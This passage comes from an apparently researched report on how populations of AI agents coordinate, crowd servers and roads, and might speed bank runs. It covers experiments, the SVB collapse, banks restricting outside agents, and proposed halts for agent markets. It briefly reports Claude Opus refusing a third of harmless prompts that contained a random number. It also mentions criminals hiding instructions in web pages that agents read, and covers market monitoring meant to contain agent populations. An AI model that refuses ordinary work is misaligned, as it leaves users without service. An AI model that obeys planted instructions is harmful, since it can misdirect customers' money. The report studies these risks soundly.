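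When agents chose freely in all four rounds and saw the request counts, the same 69 words cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent, even with the compact layout. The reminder, which was about as long, cut them only to 52 per cent, so most of the benefit came from telling the agents that A could recover.

An earlier study by the same group, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), also found that the format of a report affects how agents behave. In it, 17 copies of a model each had a position on a circle, and they repeatedly read where the others were and chose to move forward, stay or move back. When the text described the positions with a few summary numbers, agents running GPT-5.4 mini gathered in all 12 runs in which they moved in the direction they chose. They never did when the text gave a histogram showing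 how many agents were in each section of the circle.

Claude agents did the opposite when each move was large, gathering when shown histograms but not when shown summary numbers. The agents had no goal and no service to leave, so the experiment can't establish which format is safer for a status page. It does suggest that the format that keeps one model's agents apart may bring another model's agents together.

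### Nine jobs and eight places

The server experiment's next test was whether agents would use the discovery that server A had recovered. In round 3, the code sent one agent to A, where it succeeded, and the other 11 to B, where two succeeded. The remaining nine agents had one round left. Some groups saw a record of the success at A and others did not, but all had read that a recovery would last. With Haiku, all nine agents chose A in each of the 24 groups that saw the record, compared with about a quarter of agents in the groups that did not.

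If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. With all nine at A, this gives 6. If two of them had gone to B, it would have been 8. An agent that knew the other eight would choose A should have switched, since it had a six in nine chance of success at A and would have been certain of a place at B.

However, the nine agents had read identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so the best they could do was choose at random. If each picks A with probability 7/9, seven pick it on average.

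| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 27% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 31% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9% |
| 4 or fewer | 5 or more | 6 or fewer | 3% |

The average is 7.37 jobs. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that agents choosing independently can average at most 7.40, which requires each agent to pick A with probability 0.74. If agents knew the numbers and cared only about their own jobs, then in equilibrium each would pick A with probability 0.81, both servers would offer the same chance of success, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs. That is about a tenth of a job below the maximum for independent choices, whereas the group falls 1.4 jobs below it when all agents pick the same server.

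The researchers repeated the test with five models. After seeing the record, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed 6.0 jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured B, the smaller one, and completed 4.9. Medium reasoning effort, which Sol and Opus used, did not solve the problem. In a separate test, telling Luna's and Haiku's agents that nine of them remained did not help overall either.

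Sharing the record did not create the waste. It greatly helped Sol's groups, which completed only 2.1 jobs without it. It made almost no difference to the number of jobs Luna's and Haiku's groups completed in this run, because about half of their agents chose A without it. In an earlier run with the same prompts, only about a quarter did. The researchers conclude that such rates are not fixed properties of a model.

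Copies of one model had chosen differently from each other in the fund game, but the success record made the answer more obvious here, and most of these agents gave that answer.

Unanimity costs nothing if the popular server can handle all the jobs in time. With n jobs left, h rounds to go and capacities a and b, the number of jobs lost when every agent keeps choosing A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

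For nine jobs, one round and capacities of 6 and 2, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. With only six jobs left, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. An operator who sees every agent choose the same server therefore needs to know the deadlines and the capacity before treating this behavior as a fault.

### Giving each agent a different number

The researchers then put a random number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both kinds of group used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in which agents were grouped together. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

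| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A in 74 per cent of decisions with shared numbers and 73 per cent with different ones, yet the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs on average. When all nine agents had the same number, they tended to respond to it in the same way. In 17 of 24 groups they all went to A, and in the other seven most went to B, where only two could succeed. In a separate test, Sol seemed to choose B in response to high numbers. It never chose B with a number below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 decisions with a higher one.

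The method failed with Haiku, whose agents ignored the numbers, and it barely changed Luna's choices. In the five-model test, Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number, and the study does not explain why.

A rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and let the others choose helped Haiku, which completed 7.33 jobs. Luna did worse under the same rule, because more than half of the Luna agents that could choose also went to B. When the rule also sent everyone else to A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, but Luna did no better than before.

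Even if every agent follows the rule perfectly, the group will sometimes have too many low numbers or too few. The agents can complete eight jobs every time only if something assigns the jobs to servers. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that sends each job to a server and subtracts it from the remaining capacity before placing the next, much like Mitzenmacher's board that records each arrival. They have not tested this, and they note that a simple scheduling program might do as well.

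### Numbers that differ in the wrong place

Agents can also pick up unintended signals from identifiers, the long codes that software gives to users and records. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent in a group of four copies decided whether to take part in an activity. The goal was for a third of them to take part, and the loss was the square of the difference between the actual share and one third. Each prompt contained an identifier.

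GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a number and take part if it was in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choices. When all four agents had the same identifier, about a third still took part on average, but in about nine in ten groups all four made the same choice. For a target q of one third, the variance formula for correlated agents predicts an average loss of q(1 − q)/4, or 0.056, if four agents choose independently, and q(1 − q), or 0.222, if their choices are fully correlated. The measured losses with a shared identifier were 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini.

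Agents can fail to act independently even when their identifiers differ. One common type of identifier begins with the time of its creation, so four created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. These identifiers were all small when read as numbers, and 93 to 95 per cent of the agents took part. The loss rose to nearly 0.4. A company that gave each agent its own identifier of this type might wrongly believe it had made the agents independent.

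Telling agents to choose at random and independently of one another helped only partly. When the agents in a group shared an identifier, 61 per cent of Sol's groups and 69 per cent of Gemini's were still unanimous. When agents were given private random numbers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when the number was below one third, in all 768 answers. Having ordinary software generate the random numbers is therefore safer than asking the models to be random. Private numbers spread agents over servers as jitter spreads retries over time, but only if the model uses them.

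### A warning that kept drivers on the crowded road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads every day. A road with n of the N drivers took 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When agents knew only their own recent travel times, nearly all of them changed roads each morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut the average to 64 minutes.

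The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and might crowd the recommended road. About 96 per cent of agents then used the same road, and the average travel time rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95 minutes but could cut this to 26 by switching if no one else did. Few agents switched, and all ten populations were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds.

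The agents' written reasons often mentioned other drivers switching. If every agent avoids the empty road because it expects the others to take it, the road stays empty. Acting on the forecast makes it wrong, as in the El Farol bar problem, but the agents did not learn from this.

Warning only some of the agents worked better. When agents saw yesterday's travel times instead of the tip, about 70 per cent chose the road that had been less crowded, and when they received the tip with the warning, only 4 per cent did. If a share w of the population receives the warning, an even split requires

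0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.5

which gives a w of about 0.3. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The simple mixture predicts even better results than these, because it leaves out most of the day-to-day variation.

The effect also depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither became stuck on one road. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini took the emptier road more often and averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck when given only the tip. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

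People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people regularly followed the reports and others regularly avoided the recommended road, and these habits roughly balanced out.

In groups that mixed people and agents, people moved to the road that the agents avoided. With 5 people and 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips 80. So a few users who choose differently can reduce congestion for a crowd of similar agents, and those few benefit most. If the agents were working for customers, those customers would have the longer trips.

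### Diverse models with scarce and ample capacity

Running agents on different models is another way to make them differ. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that this can help or harm, depending on capacity. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They ran on small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, chosen to represent on-device AI.

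Each model read a list of recent demand and predicted the next number. Code then calculated L, the model's probability that demand would fit within capacity, and the agent tried to use the resource with probability

pL + (1 − p)(1 − L)

An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. In some versions, p changes as the agent learns from its results.

Diverse, learning models overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did when capacity was below about half the number of agents, but almost never when it was above that level. Letting agents form groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and slightly increased it when capacity was ample. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical, cheap software in the cars, but that with five stations it should invest in diverse models that learn.

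The experiment only weakly supports that advice. The simplest population, which Johnson describes as identical models, consists of seven independent coin flips, each with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Real cars could match this only if their software knew both numbers and chose at random. Under scarcity, identical models that learned from experience did worse than any other population.

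The crossover at one half may also result largely from the design, since seven agents deciding by fair coin flips would produce a similar pattern. The agents' starting values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if all seven models made the same forecast, the average chance of trying would be exactly one half, whatever the capacity.

| Places for seven agents | Overload if each tries with probability 1/2 | Overload if the probability matches capacity |
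|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 32% |
| 5 | 6% | 36% |

With five places, agents deciding by fair coin flips rarely cause an overload because only 3.5 of them try on average. Johnson also reports that in the version with groups, demand stayed around three or four when there was room for more. Some of the apparent success with ample capacity therefore reflects places left unused. Johnson instead explains the results by the agents forming two opposing groups of about three, which fit within four places but not two. Both explanations could be partly right, since learning changed the agents' starting values.

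Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger commercial models in groups of three or four and told them the capacity. With four agents and two places, the larger models caused an overload in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, compared with 31.25 per cent expected if each agent flipped a fair coin. But the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added, so size may not be the cause. Personality had a larger effect. With three agents and one place, optimistic agents caused an overload in 89 per cent of rounds and cautious ones in 25 per cent.

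The figure for the larger models is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so if overloads occur in 72.5 per cent of rounds, each agent must on average contribute to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 large-model agents in a category whose members averaged only 21 per cent.

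### From small groups to deployed agents

In most real systems, ordinary software chooses the server, and it can use a method such as picking two servers at random and using the better one. The experiments are more relevant where agents choose a provider or tool for themselves. Such agents would have different tasks, prompts and histories, and would not all decide at the same moment, which should spread their choices to some extent. But the drivers in the road experiment also had different histories, and the shared warning still aligned their choices.

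Mixing models may help less than expected. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and Gemini models the same identifiers, the models' answers agreed in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for independent choices. They did not test groups containing both, and models that used different rules agreed less. The server results also do not predict how often a deployed model would crowd a server, because a change of layout alone moved Haiku from almost never trying A to almost always trying it. An operator would have to test groups of agents with its own prompts, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompts changed.

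The small size of the groups matters less, and it probably makes private random numbers look less useful than they would be on a large service. Suppose 900 agents choose between servers with room for 600 and 200. If each independently picks the larger server with probability 0.72, about 650 will choose it, with a standard deviation of 13. Both servers are full as long as that number stays between 600 and 700, so the group would complete all 800 jobs almost every time. If all 900 chose the larger server, the group would complete only 600.

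## Bank deposits, from Silicon Valley Bank to AI assistants

Depositors who leave a bank that is short of cash make things worse for those who stay, as in the fund example, unlike users who leave a crowded server. Governments have three main defences against this feedback. In 2026, bankers and regulators began to argue about whether these defences would work if AI assistants moved customers' money for them. The closest precedent is a bank run in March 2023, when people made the decision to withdraw themselves but could do it from a phone.

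### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture-capital funds that invested in them. It had put much of their money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that day. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals equalled about four-fifths of the $173 billion in deposits it held at the end of 2022.

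US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 for each customer at each bank. According to the Fed's review, 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, because many start-ups kept all their cash there, including next month's wages. These customers also shared investors, and a fund that advised one of its companies to leave the bank usually advised the others to leave too.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, by Shreshth Rajan and Christopher Ruaño, draws on two later studies of the episode. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner used payments data to identify 22 banks with outflows that looked like a run. A small number of large depositors drove these outflows, and the banks tended to have weak balance sheets. Cookson and colleagues concluded that Twitter activity fuelled the run on SVB and was associated with distress at other regional banks. A few accounts produced a disproportionate share of the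 retweets about SVB in their data.

The announcement of 8 March was a common signal, and some depositors would have left because of it, whatever others did. But SVB could sell its bonds only below face value, so each withdrawal also made the remaining deposits less safe. The run was probably both correlated withdrawal and a feedback cascade. Payment records show how much money left and when, but not which customers would have stayed if others had, so they are not enough to estimate a branching ratio.

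### Insurance, suspension and emergency loans

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It has $8 in cash, and bonds that will repay $100 in six years but would sell for only $85 today. Once the cash is gone, the bank has to sell bonds that would have repaid about $1.18 for each $1 it pays out. Ignoring interest, if no more than 53 depositors withdraw, the bank can still pay everyone who waits until the bonds mature.

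| Depositors who withdraw | What each of the others gets in the end |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.35 |

The proportions are close to the ones that Rajan and Ruaño use for SVB.

Deposit insurance replaces the right-hand column with 1.00 for insured depositors, so they have no reason to leave. It does not have to cover everybody. If 47 of the 100 are insured and stay, the bank survives even if the other 53 all leave. At SVB, 6 per cent of deposits were insured. Banks pay a premium for the insurance, and it weakens discipline because insured depositors have no reason to care how much risk their bank takes. In March 2023 the US authorities guaranteed all of SVB's deposits two days after closing it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, later estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature Bank had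 cost about $16 billion, and it charged other banks to recover the money.

A bank can also suspend withdrawals. If it stops paying after the fiftieth withdrawal, the remaining 50 depositors have a claim on bonds that will repay 50.6. None of them needs to fear a loss, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model, knowing this can keep a run from starting. But suspension hurts depositors who need their money, since a start-up can't pay wages with bonds that mature in six years. Anyone who may need cash soon also has a reason to withdraw early, before a suspension, which is the same magnet effect that trading halts have.

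The third defence is a lender of last resort, usually a central bank, which lends against assets that a bank cannot sell quickly at full value. If the central bank lends 92 against the bonds, the bank can pay all 100 depositors without selling bonds. When one depositor leaves, the others then lose nothing, as in the fund example when c is zero. But if the bonds earn 2 per cent and the loan costs 5, the debt grows from 92 to more than 100 in three years, and the bonds don't repay for another three. Emergency lending therefore saves a bank if its depositors come back. Otherwise it delays the failure, and the central bank may bear part of the loss.

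Such loans also need preparation. Supervisors found that SVB could not raise enough cash or collateral in time and had not prepared to use its emergency sources. After it failed, the Fed offered other banks loans against government-backed bonds at face value. A group of large banks also deposited $30 billion of their own money in First Republic, a San Francisco bank with 68 per cent of its deposits uninsured, but it still failed on 1 May.

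Insurance is in place before a run begins, but suspension and lending both require someone to act before withdrawals pass the tipping point. SVB's supervisors had about a day to do so.

### Replaying March 2023 with language models

Rajan and Ruaño simulated the episode using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to decide for every depositor. They modeled SVB, First Republic and a healthier regional bank, with 50 depositors each, over 50 rounds that each represented four hours. In each round, a depositor read its bank's cash, assets and deposits, a figure for the bank's risk of failure, the share of depositors who had left in the previous round, and posts from the depositors it was connected to. It then withdrew everything or stayed, and could write a post of its own.

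Departures feed back through the risk figure. If a share w of the depositors withdraws in a round, the program changes the figure by

0.15w − 0.01(1 − w)

so the figure rises if at least four of the 50 leave and falls otherwise. A bank pays out at most 10 per cent of its original deposits in a round, and requests above that lapse. The program closes SVB when total withdrawals pass 25 per cent, First Republic at 35 and the regional bank at 40.

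The researchers used the Twitter data to shape the network, in which a few depositors have a large audience. They set the links between SVB and First Republic at 5 per cent and those between SVB and the regional bank at 0.1 per cent. Each bank has 50 depositors, and 0.1 per cent of 50 is less than one person, so the regional bank was probably almost cut off from the start.

In the one language-model run that the paper reports in detail, SVB failed after losing 30 per cent of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40 per cent. The regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. Overall, 34.5 per cent of insured depositors withdrew, compared with 81.3 per cent of uninsured ones. Rajan and Ruaño take this as a sign that insurance removes the motive to withdraw.

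The direction is plausible, but the numbers don't fit together. If those rates applied across all depositors, the overall share withdrawing would be between 34.5 and 81.3 per cent, but the three banks' totals average about 25. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which may arise because the rates measure depositors who asked to leave, while the totals measure money the banks paid out. The totals may also reflect the program's rules more than the depositors' behaviour. The program has a limit of 10 per cent a round, and 30 is the first multiple of ten above SVB's closing threshold, while 40 is the first above First Republic's.

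It is also strange that a third of the insured depositors left, since they had nothing to lose by staying. If AI assistants behaved like that, insurance would be a much weaker defence than it is with people. But the prompt may be responsible. The published prompt for a single bank lists reasons to withdraw, such as a rising risk figure, worried neighbours and heavy withdrawals in the last round, and the one for three banks gives explicit cut-offs for the risk figure. A model that followed such a list would leave whether or not it was insured.

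A larger set of simulations switched the links between SVB and First Republic on and off. "Bridges" are depositors or connections that the two banks share, the "network" is the web of posts within each bank, and "spillover" is the direct effect of news about SVB's trouble in raising First Republic's apparent risk.

| Links switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
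| Spillover only | 1 |
| Network only | 1 |
| Bridges only | 4 |
| Bridges and network | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

The jump from 4 to 13 is the most useful result in the paper. A few shared customers carry the alarm to the second bank, whose own network then spreads it, so a supervisor who looked at either link alone would underestimate the danger. The paper's claim about a tipping point is less secure. Rajan and Ruaño report that First Republic survives more often than not when the spillover is below about 0.10, but with bridges and network at their normal settings, it failed in 13 of 20 runs with no spillover.

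The paper also does not show that its simulation predicts runs better than theory does. It says depositors in a global game would withdraw if their signal fell below 0.251, and it puts SVB's true value at 0.93. By that rule almost everyone would stay, but the paper concludes that more than 99 per cent would withdraw.

### What a replay can show

The right banks fail in the right order, but this is weak evidence that the simulated depositors behave realistically. OpenAI trained gpt-4.1-mini well after March 2023, so its training data almost certainly include accounts of which banks failed and in what order. The paper doesn't discuss this. The researchers also scripted some of the events. SVB's risk figure climbs on a set schedule and then jumps, and First Republic receives its support in a set round. They chose SVB's closing threshold to match the real outflow of 9 March.

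When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, they got the same ordering and a tipping point in the same place. A formula can't draw on training data about 2023, so recall probably didn't produce the pattern. But the match also means that the language models added little to the pattern, and that the results mostly reflect the network and balance sheets the researchers built.

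In one separate check on the model's behaviour, the researchers gave it a laboratory game in which people had chosen between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model moved towards the safer one, as people had, though its choices varied less than theirs. This supports using the model as a rough stand-in for a person in a simple game, but it is weaker evidence for using it to simulate a crisis that may have been described in its training data.

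A better test would swap the accounts of First Republic and the regional bank and see whether failure depended on the numbers or the name. Another would use a run that happened after the model's training ended. Neither would show how an AI assistant would treat its customer's savings, because the models in this study were playing people. Their prompt asked them to imagine a depositor "during a possible bank run", which suggests a run to every depositor before it has seen any evidence of one. In FRAIL, the simulated bank whose depositors also decided round by round, the models did at least choose for themselves.

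### An assistant that looks for better rates

Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched a personal AI assistant called Muse in September 2026. On 27 September Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published an essay titled "Is an agentic bank run coming?". Checking accounts in the United States pay 0.1 per cent on average and savings accounts 0.4 per cent. Slok listed 11 online banks and finance apps that paid between 3.3 and 5 per cent. At those rates $10,000 earns $330 to $500 a year, compared with $10 in an average checking account. Most people leave their money where it is because moving it is a nuisance. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* explains that an agent could move the money for them and bring it back in time to pay the bills.

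If every household used such an agent, Slok argued, banks could lose much of the cheap funding behind their loans. World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* points out that this differs from an ordinary run, because the agents would be moving money to earn more interest rather than to escape a failing bank. A customer who wants 4 per cent will leave even a safe bank, and her leaving gives other customers no new reason to go. It may even give them a reason to stay, since a bank that is losing deposits can raise its rate.

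The banks that receive the money also have limits. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. SoFi, one of the banks on Slok's list, had $46.8 billion in deposits at the end of June, according to Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty*. Taking in a tenth of that $1.6 trillion would more than quadruple its deposits, and SoFi would probably cut its rate long before then. Chasing rates is therefore closer to congestion than to a run, even if agents all rush to the same account as they did to the same server.

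The outflow can still harm banks. Paying 3 per cent on the $1.6 trillion would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined profits. That estimate is high, since many customers keep such balances to make payments and would not move all of them. Still, Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, which is among the banks with the most to lose, told clients that the movement of idle cash was a real threat to the industry's margins.

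A lasting outflow can also make a sudden one more likely. Take a bank with 100 in deposits and 108 in assets that earn 4 per cent. It pays 0.1 per cent on deposits and spends 2.5 a year on staff and branches, so its annual profit is about 1.7. If agents make it pay 4 per cent on a share of its deposits, the profit is gone once that share reaches 44 per cent. A bank stuck with older bonds at 2 per cent would get there much sooner. After a few years of losses, its large depositors would have good reason to doubt that it was sound, and their doubts could set off a sudden outflow.

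The strongest reply is that people could already move their cash and mostly haven't. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, names technical hurdles and depositor inertia as the obstacles to any agent emptying accounts soon. The inertia argument is weaker than it looks because these agents are meant to overcome inertia, but customers still have to set them up and trust them with their savings. Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports that Bank of America's analysts expect banks to build their own AI tools, which would let them keep more of these customers. Slok's employer, Apollo, also has an interest here because it competes with banks as a lender.

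### A sudden run on a bank in doubt

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had led its review of SVB's failure, spoke about AI and financial stability in Milan on 16 November 2026 (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). He said that even legitimate AI agents could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports his concern that an agent might notice signs of instability and move a customer's money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could be over in minutes, before a bank could raise cash or a regulator could step in. Barr gave this as his personal view.

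Speed alone does not make a run larger. Suppose 1 per cent of a bank's deposits leave at first and each wave of departures causes another one and a half times as big. In the example with a tipping point of 53, the ninth wave takes the total past it. That happens after eight hours if people need an hour to hear about each wave and respond, and after eight minutes if agents need a minute. The branching ratio is the same in both cases, but in the slower run the bank has time to arrange a loan from the central bank.

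Agents could raise the branching ratio too. People hear of withdrawals late or not at all, whereas an agent can watch for them constantly. Constant watching also gives more chances for error. If an agent checks its bank every hour and has a one in a thousand chance each time of mistaking a rumour for a crisis, the chance that it makes this mistake at least once in a month is about 51 per cent. If thousands of agents use the same model and read the same headline, they may make the mistake in the same hour.

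However, an insured customer's agent has nothing to gain by joining a run. Most households have less than the insured limit of $250,000 in the bank, and the run on SVB came from large business depositors. An assistant that manages a family's checking account is therefore much more likely to move money for a better interest rate than to start a run. Such assistants might even make runs less likely by reducing uninsured deposits. If a customer has $400,000 at one bank, $150,000 of it is uninsured, and an agent could get all of it insured by splitting it between two banks. The agents to worry about are those that manage cash for companies, but the public debate in 2026 has mostly been about agents for households.

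That conclusion depends on agents taking insurance into account. The insured depositors in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation often did not, though their prompt was leading. A developer could easily check this by showing an assistant a series of failing banks and seeing whether it moves insured money.

Transfer limits slow a run by households. Suppose a bank has 2 million customers with $50,000 each and lets each send $10,000 a day. It can lose at most 20 per cent of its deposits in a day. If its tipping point is 53 per cent, it survives until the third day, however fast the agents are. Business customers usually have far higher limits, because they have wages and suppliers to pay. Like a suspension, a limit also gives agents a reason to start withdrawing early if they expect to need several days to move the money.

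Matching a rival's interest rate does little for a bank that depositors fear will fail. A depositor who fears losing half her money will not stay for another 4 per cent a year, and a sudden high offer may look desperate to her. FRAIL's bonuses had a similar flaw, since they paid out only if the bank survived. A bank can respond to a slow outflow by paying more, but once a run has started it needs one of the three defences.

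Few agents were able to take part, too. BTC-ECHO counted about 69,000 active on x402, a standard that lets agents make payments. Reports disagree on whether Muse could move money between accounts. BTC-ECHO describes it as already doing so, but World Journal notes that Plaid, which connects Muse to more than 12,000 US banks and apps, announced only that Muse could show customers their balances, transactions, investments and mortgages. Slok himself wrote that transfers might come soon. CNA reports that 87 per cent of the people surveyed for the Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November named AI as a risk, but the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices, not withdrawals by agents.

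### What the banks allow

Some customers had no official way to connect an agent to their account, so they gave it their username and password. The agent could then do whatever the customer could. From mid-October, several large firms announced that they would not accept this.

| Firm | Position on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in as the customer; new customer agreement from 1 January 2027 |
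| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions |
| Bank of America | Restricts their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, under terms dated 24 November 2026 |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks those it has not authorised |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them |

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes how banks' contracts with customers treat AI agents. Wells Fargo treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, accepts no duty to monitor agents, and may cut off their access at any time. JPMorgan's new agreement will also hold customers responsible for what their agents do, even though the bank forbids agents to log in. In December 2026, Wells Fargo's terms were already in effect and JPMorgan's were due to take effect within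 a few weeks.

None of these restrictions is regulation, though US regulators privately welcomed them, according to The Paypers. The most closely related rule, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October 2024, required banks to share account data with companies that a customer had authorised. A court blocked its enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026 and had not published a final rule when the banks announced their limits. In Milan, Barr made non-binding requests for strong authentication, the customer's explicit consent to each action and technical limits on what an agent can do.

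The restrictions still allow agents to read account information. Most of these firms let approved services see a customer's balance, and Schwab is building a connection that will let outside assistants look up accounts but not move money. An assistant with that access can still tell its owner to move the money elsewhere. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a human to approve withdrawals. That would prevent a run that takes eight minutes. But if a million customers get the same alert at the same moment, with a button to approve the transfer, the common signal is as strong as before and they may need only seconds to approve.

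Wells Fargo has the right to cut off agents at any time, which would in effect suspend withdrawals for customers who rely on them. Doing this early in a run could give the bank several more hours. But other customers could still log in themselves, and those who depended on an agent would be the last to withdraw. An agent whose developer had read the terms might therefore withdraw at the first hint of trouble, before the bank could cut it off.

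### Safety and cheap deposits

The banks cited safety as their reason. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, as saying, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them". A bank can't distinguish an agent with a password from the customer or a thief's program, and it keeps no separate record of what the agent did. Criminals can also hide instructions in a web page or message that an agent reads. If an agent pays the wrong person, nobody has settled whether the customer, the bank or the developer bears the loss.

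The same banks earn a lot from deposits that agents might move. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash, while keeping outside agents out. There is little evidence of harm so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money, and Morgan Stanley told the news site Axios that it had not seen any rogue agents on its systems. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes Schwab's chief executive as putting the number of attempts his firm blocks at "tens and twenties" a week. A banking source cautioned in the Gulf News report that such access isn't necessarily unauthorised if the customer handed over the password.

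Banks could have both motives. A bank with no interest in cheap deposits would still have good reason to refuse a program that poses as its customer. Barr, who has no deposits to protect, also reported that large banks cannot verify some of the agents they meet. Amazon, Delta and Yelp have blocked agents too, although they have their own commercial reasons. The banks' motives will be easier to judge when the technical objections are weaker. Meta says it is developing a protocol, called Poppy, that would let an agent identify itself to a company. If banks can recognise an agent, confirm what its owner has allowed and know who pays for mistakes, but still let it move money only into their own products, protecting cheap deposits will be the more likely explanation.

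## Proposed safeguards for large populations of agents

A bank can turn agents away from its own accounts but can't slow agents that use other banks. Several recent proposals would act on a whole population of agents by halting, dividing, delaying or registering it. None of the works proposing them reports a test on a large population of real agents, so for now the case for them rests on theory, simulation and the record of similar measures in markets, power grids and software.

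### Halts that tighten in steps

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses the risk that many limited agents working together could become as capable as one very powerful system. It proposes that agents trade with one another inside a controlled market, where software monitors the market for signs of trouble. These signs include volatility, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

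When a reading crosses its threshold, the software can start by raising transaction fees or limiting the rate of requests, either for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. The most severe step is to pause all non-essential agent activity. Each pause triggers an investigation, and full activity resumes once the investigators have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

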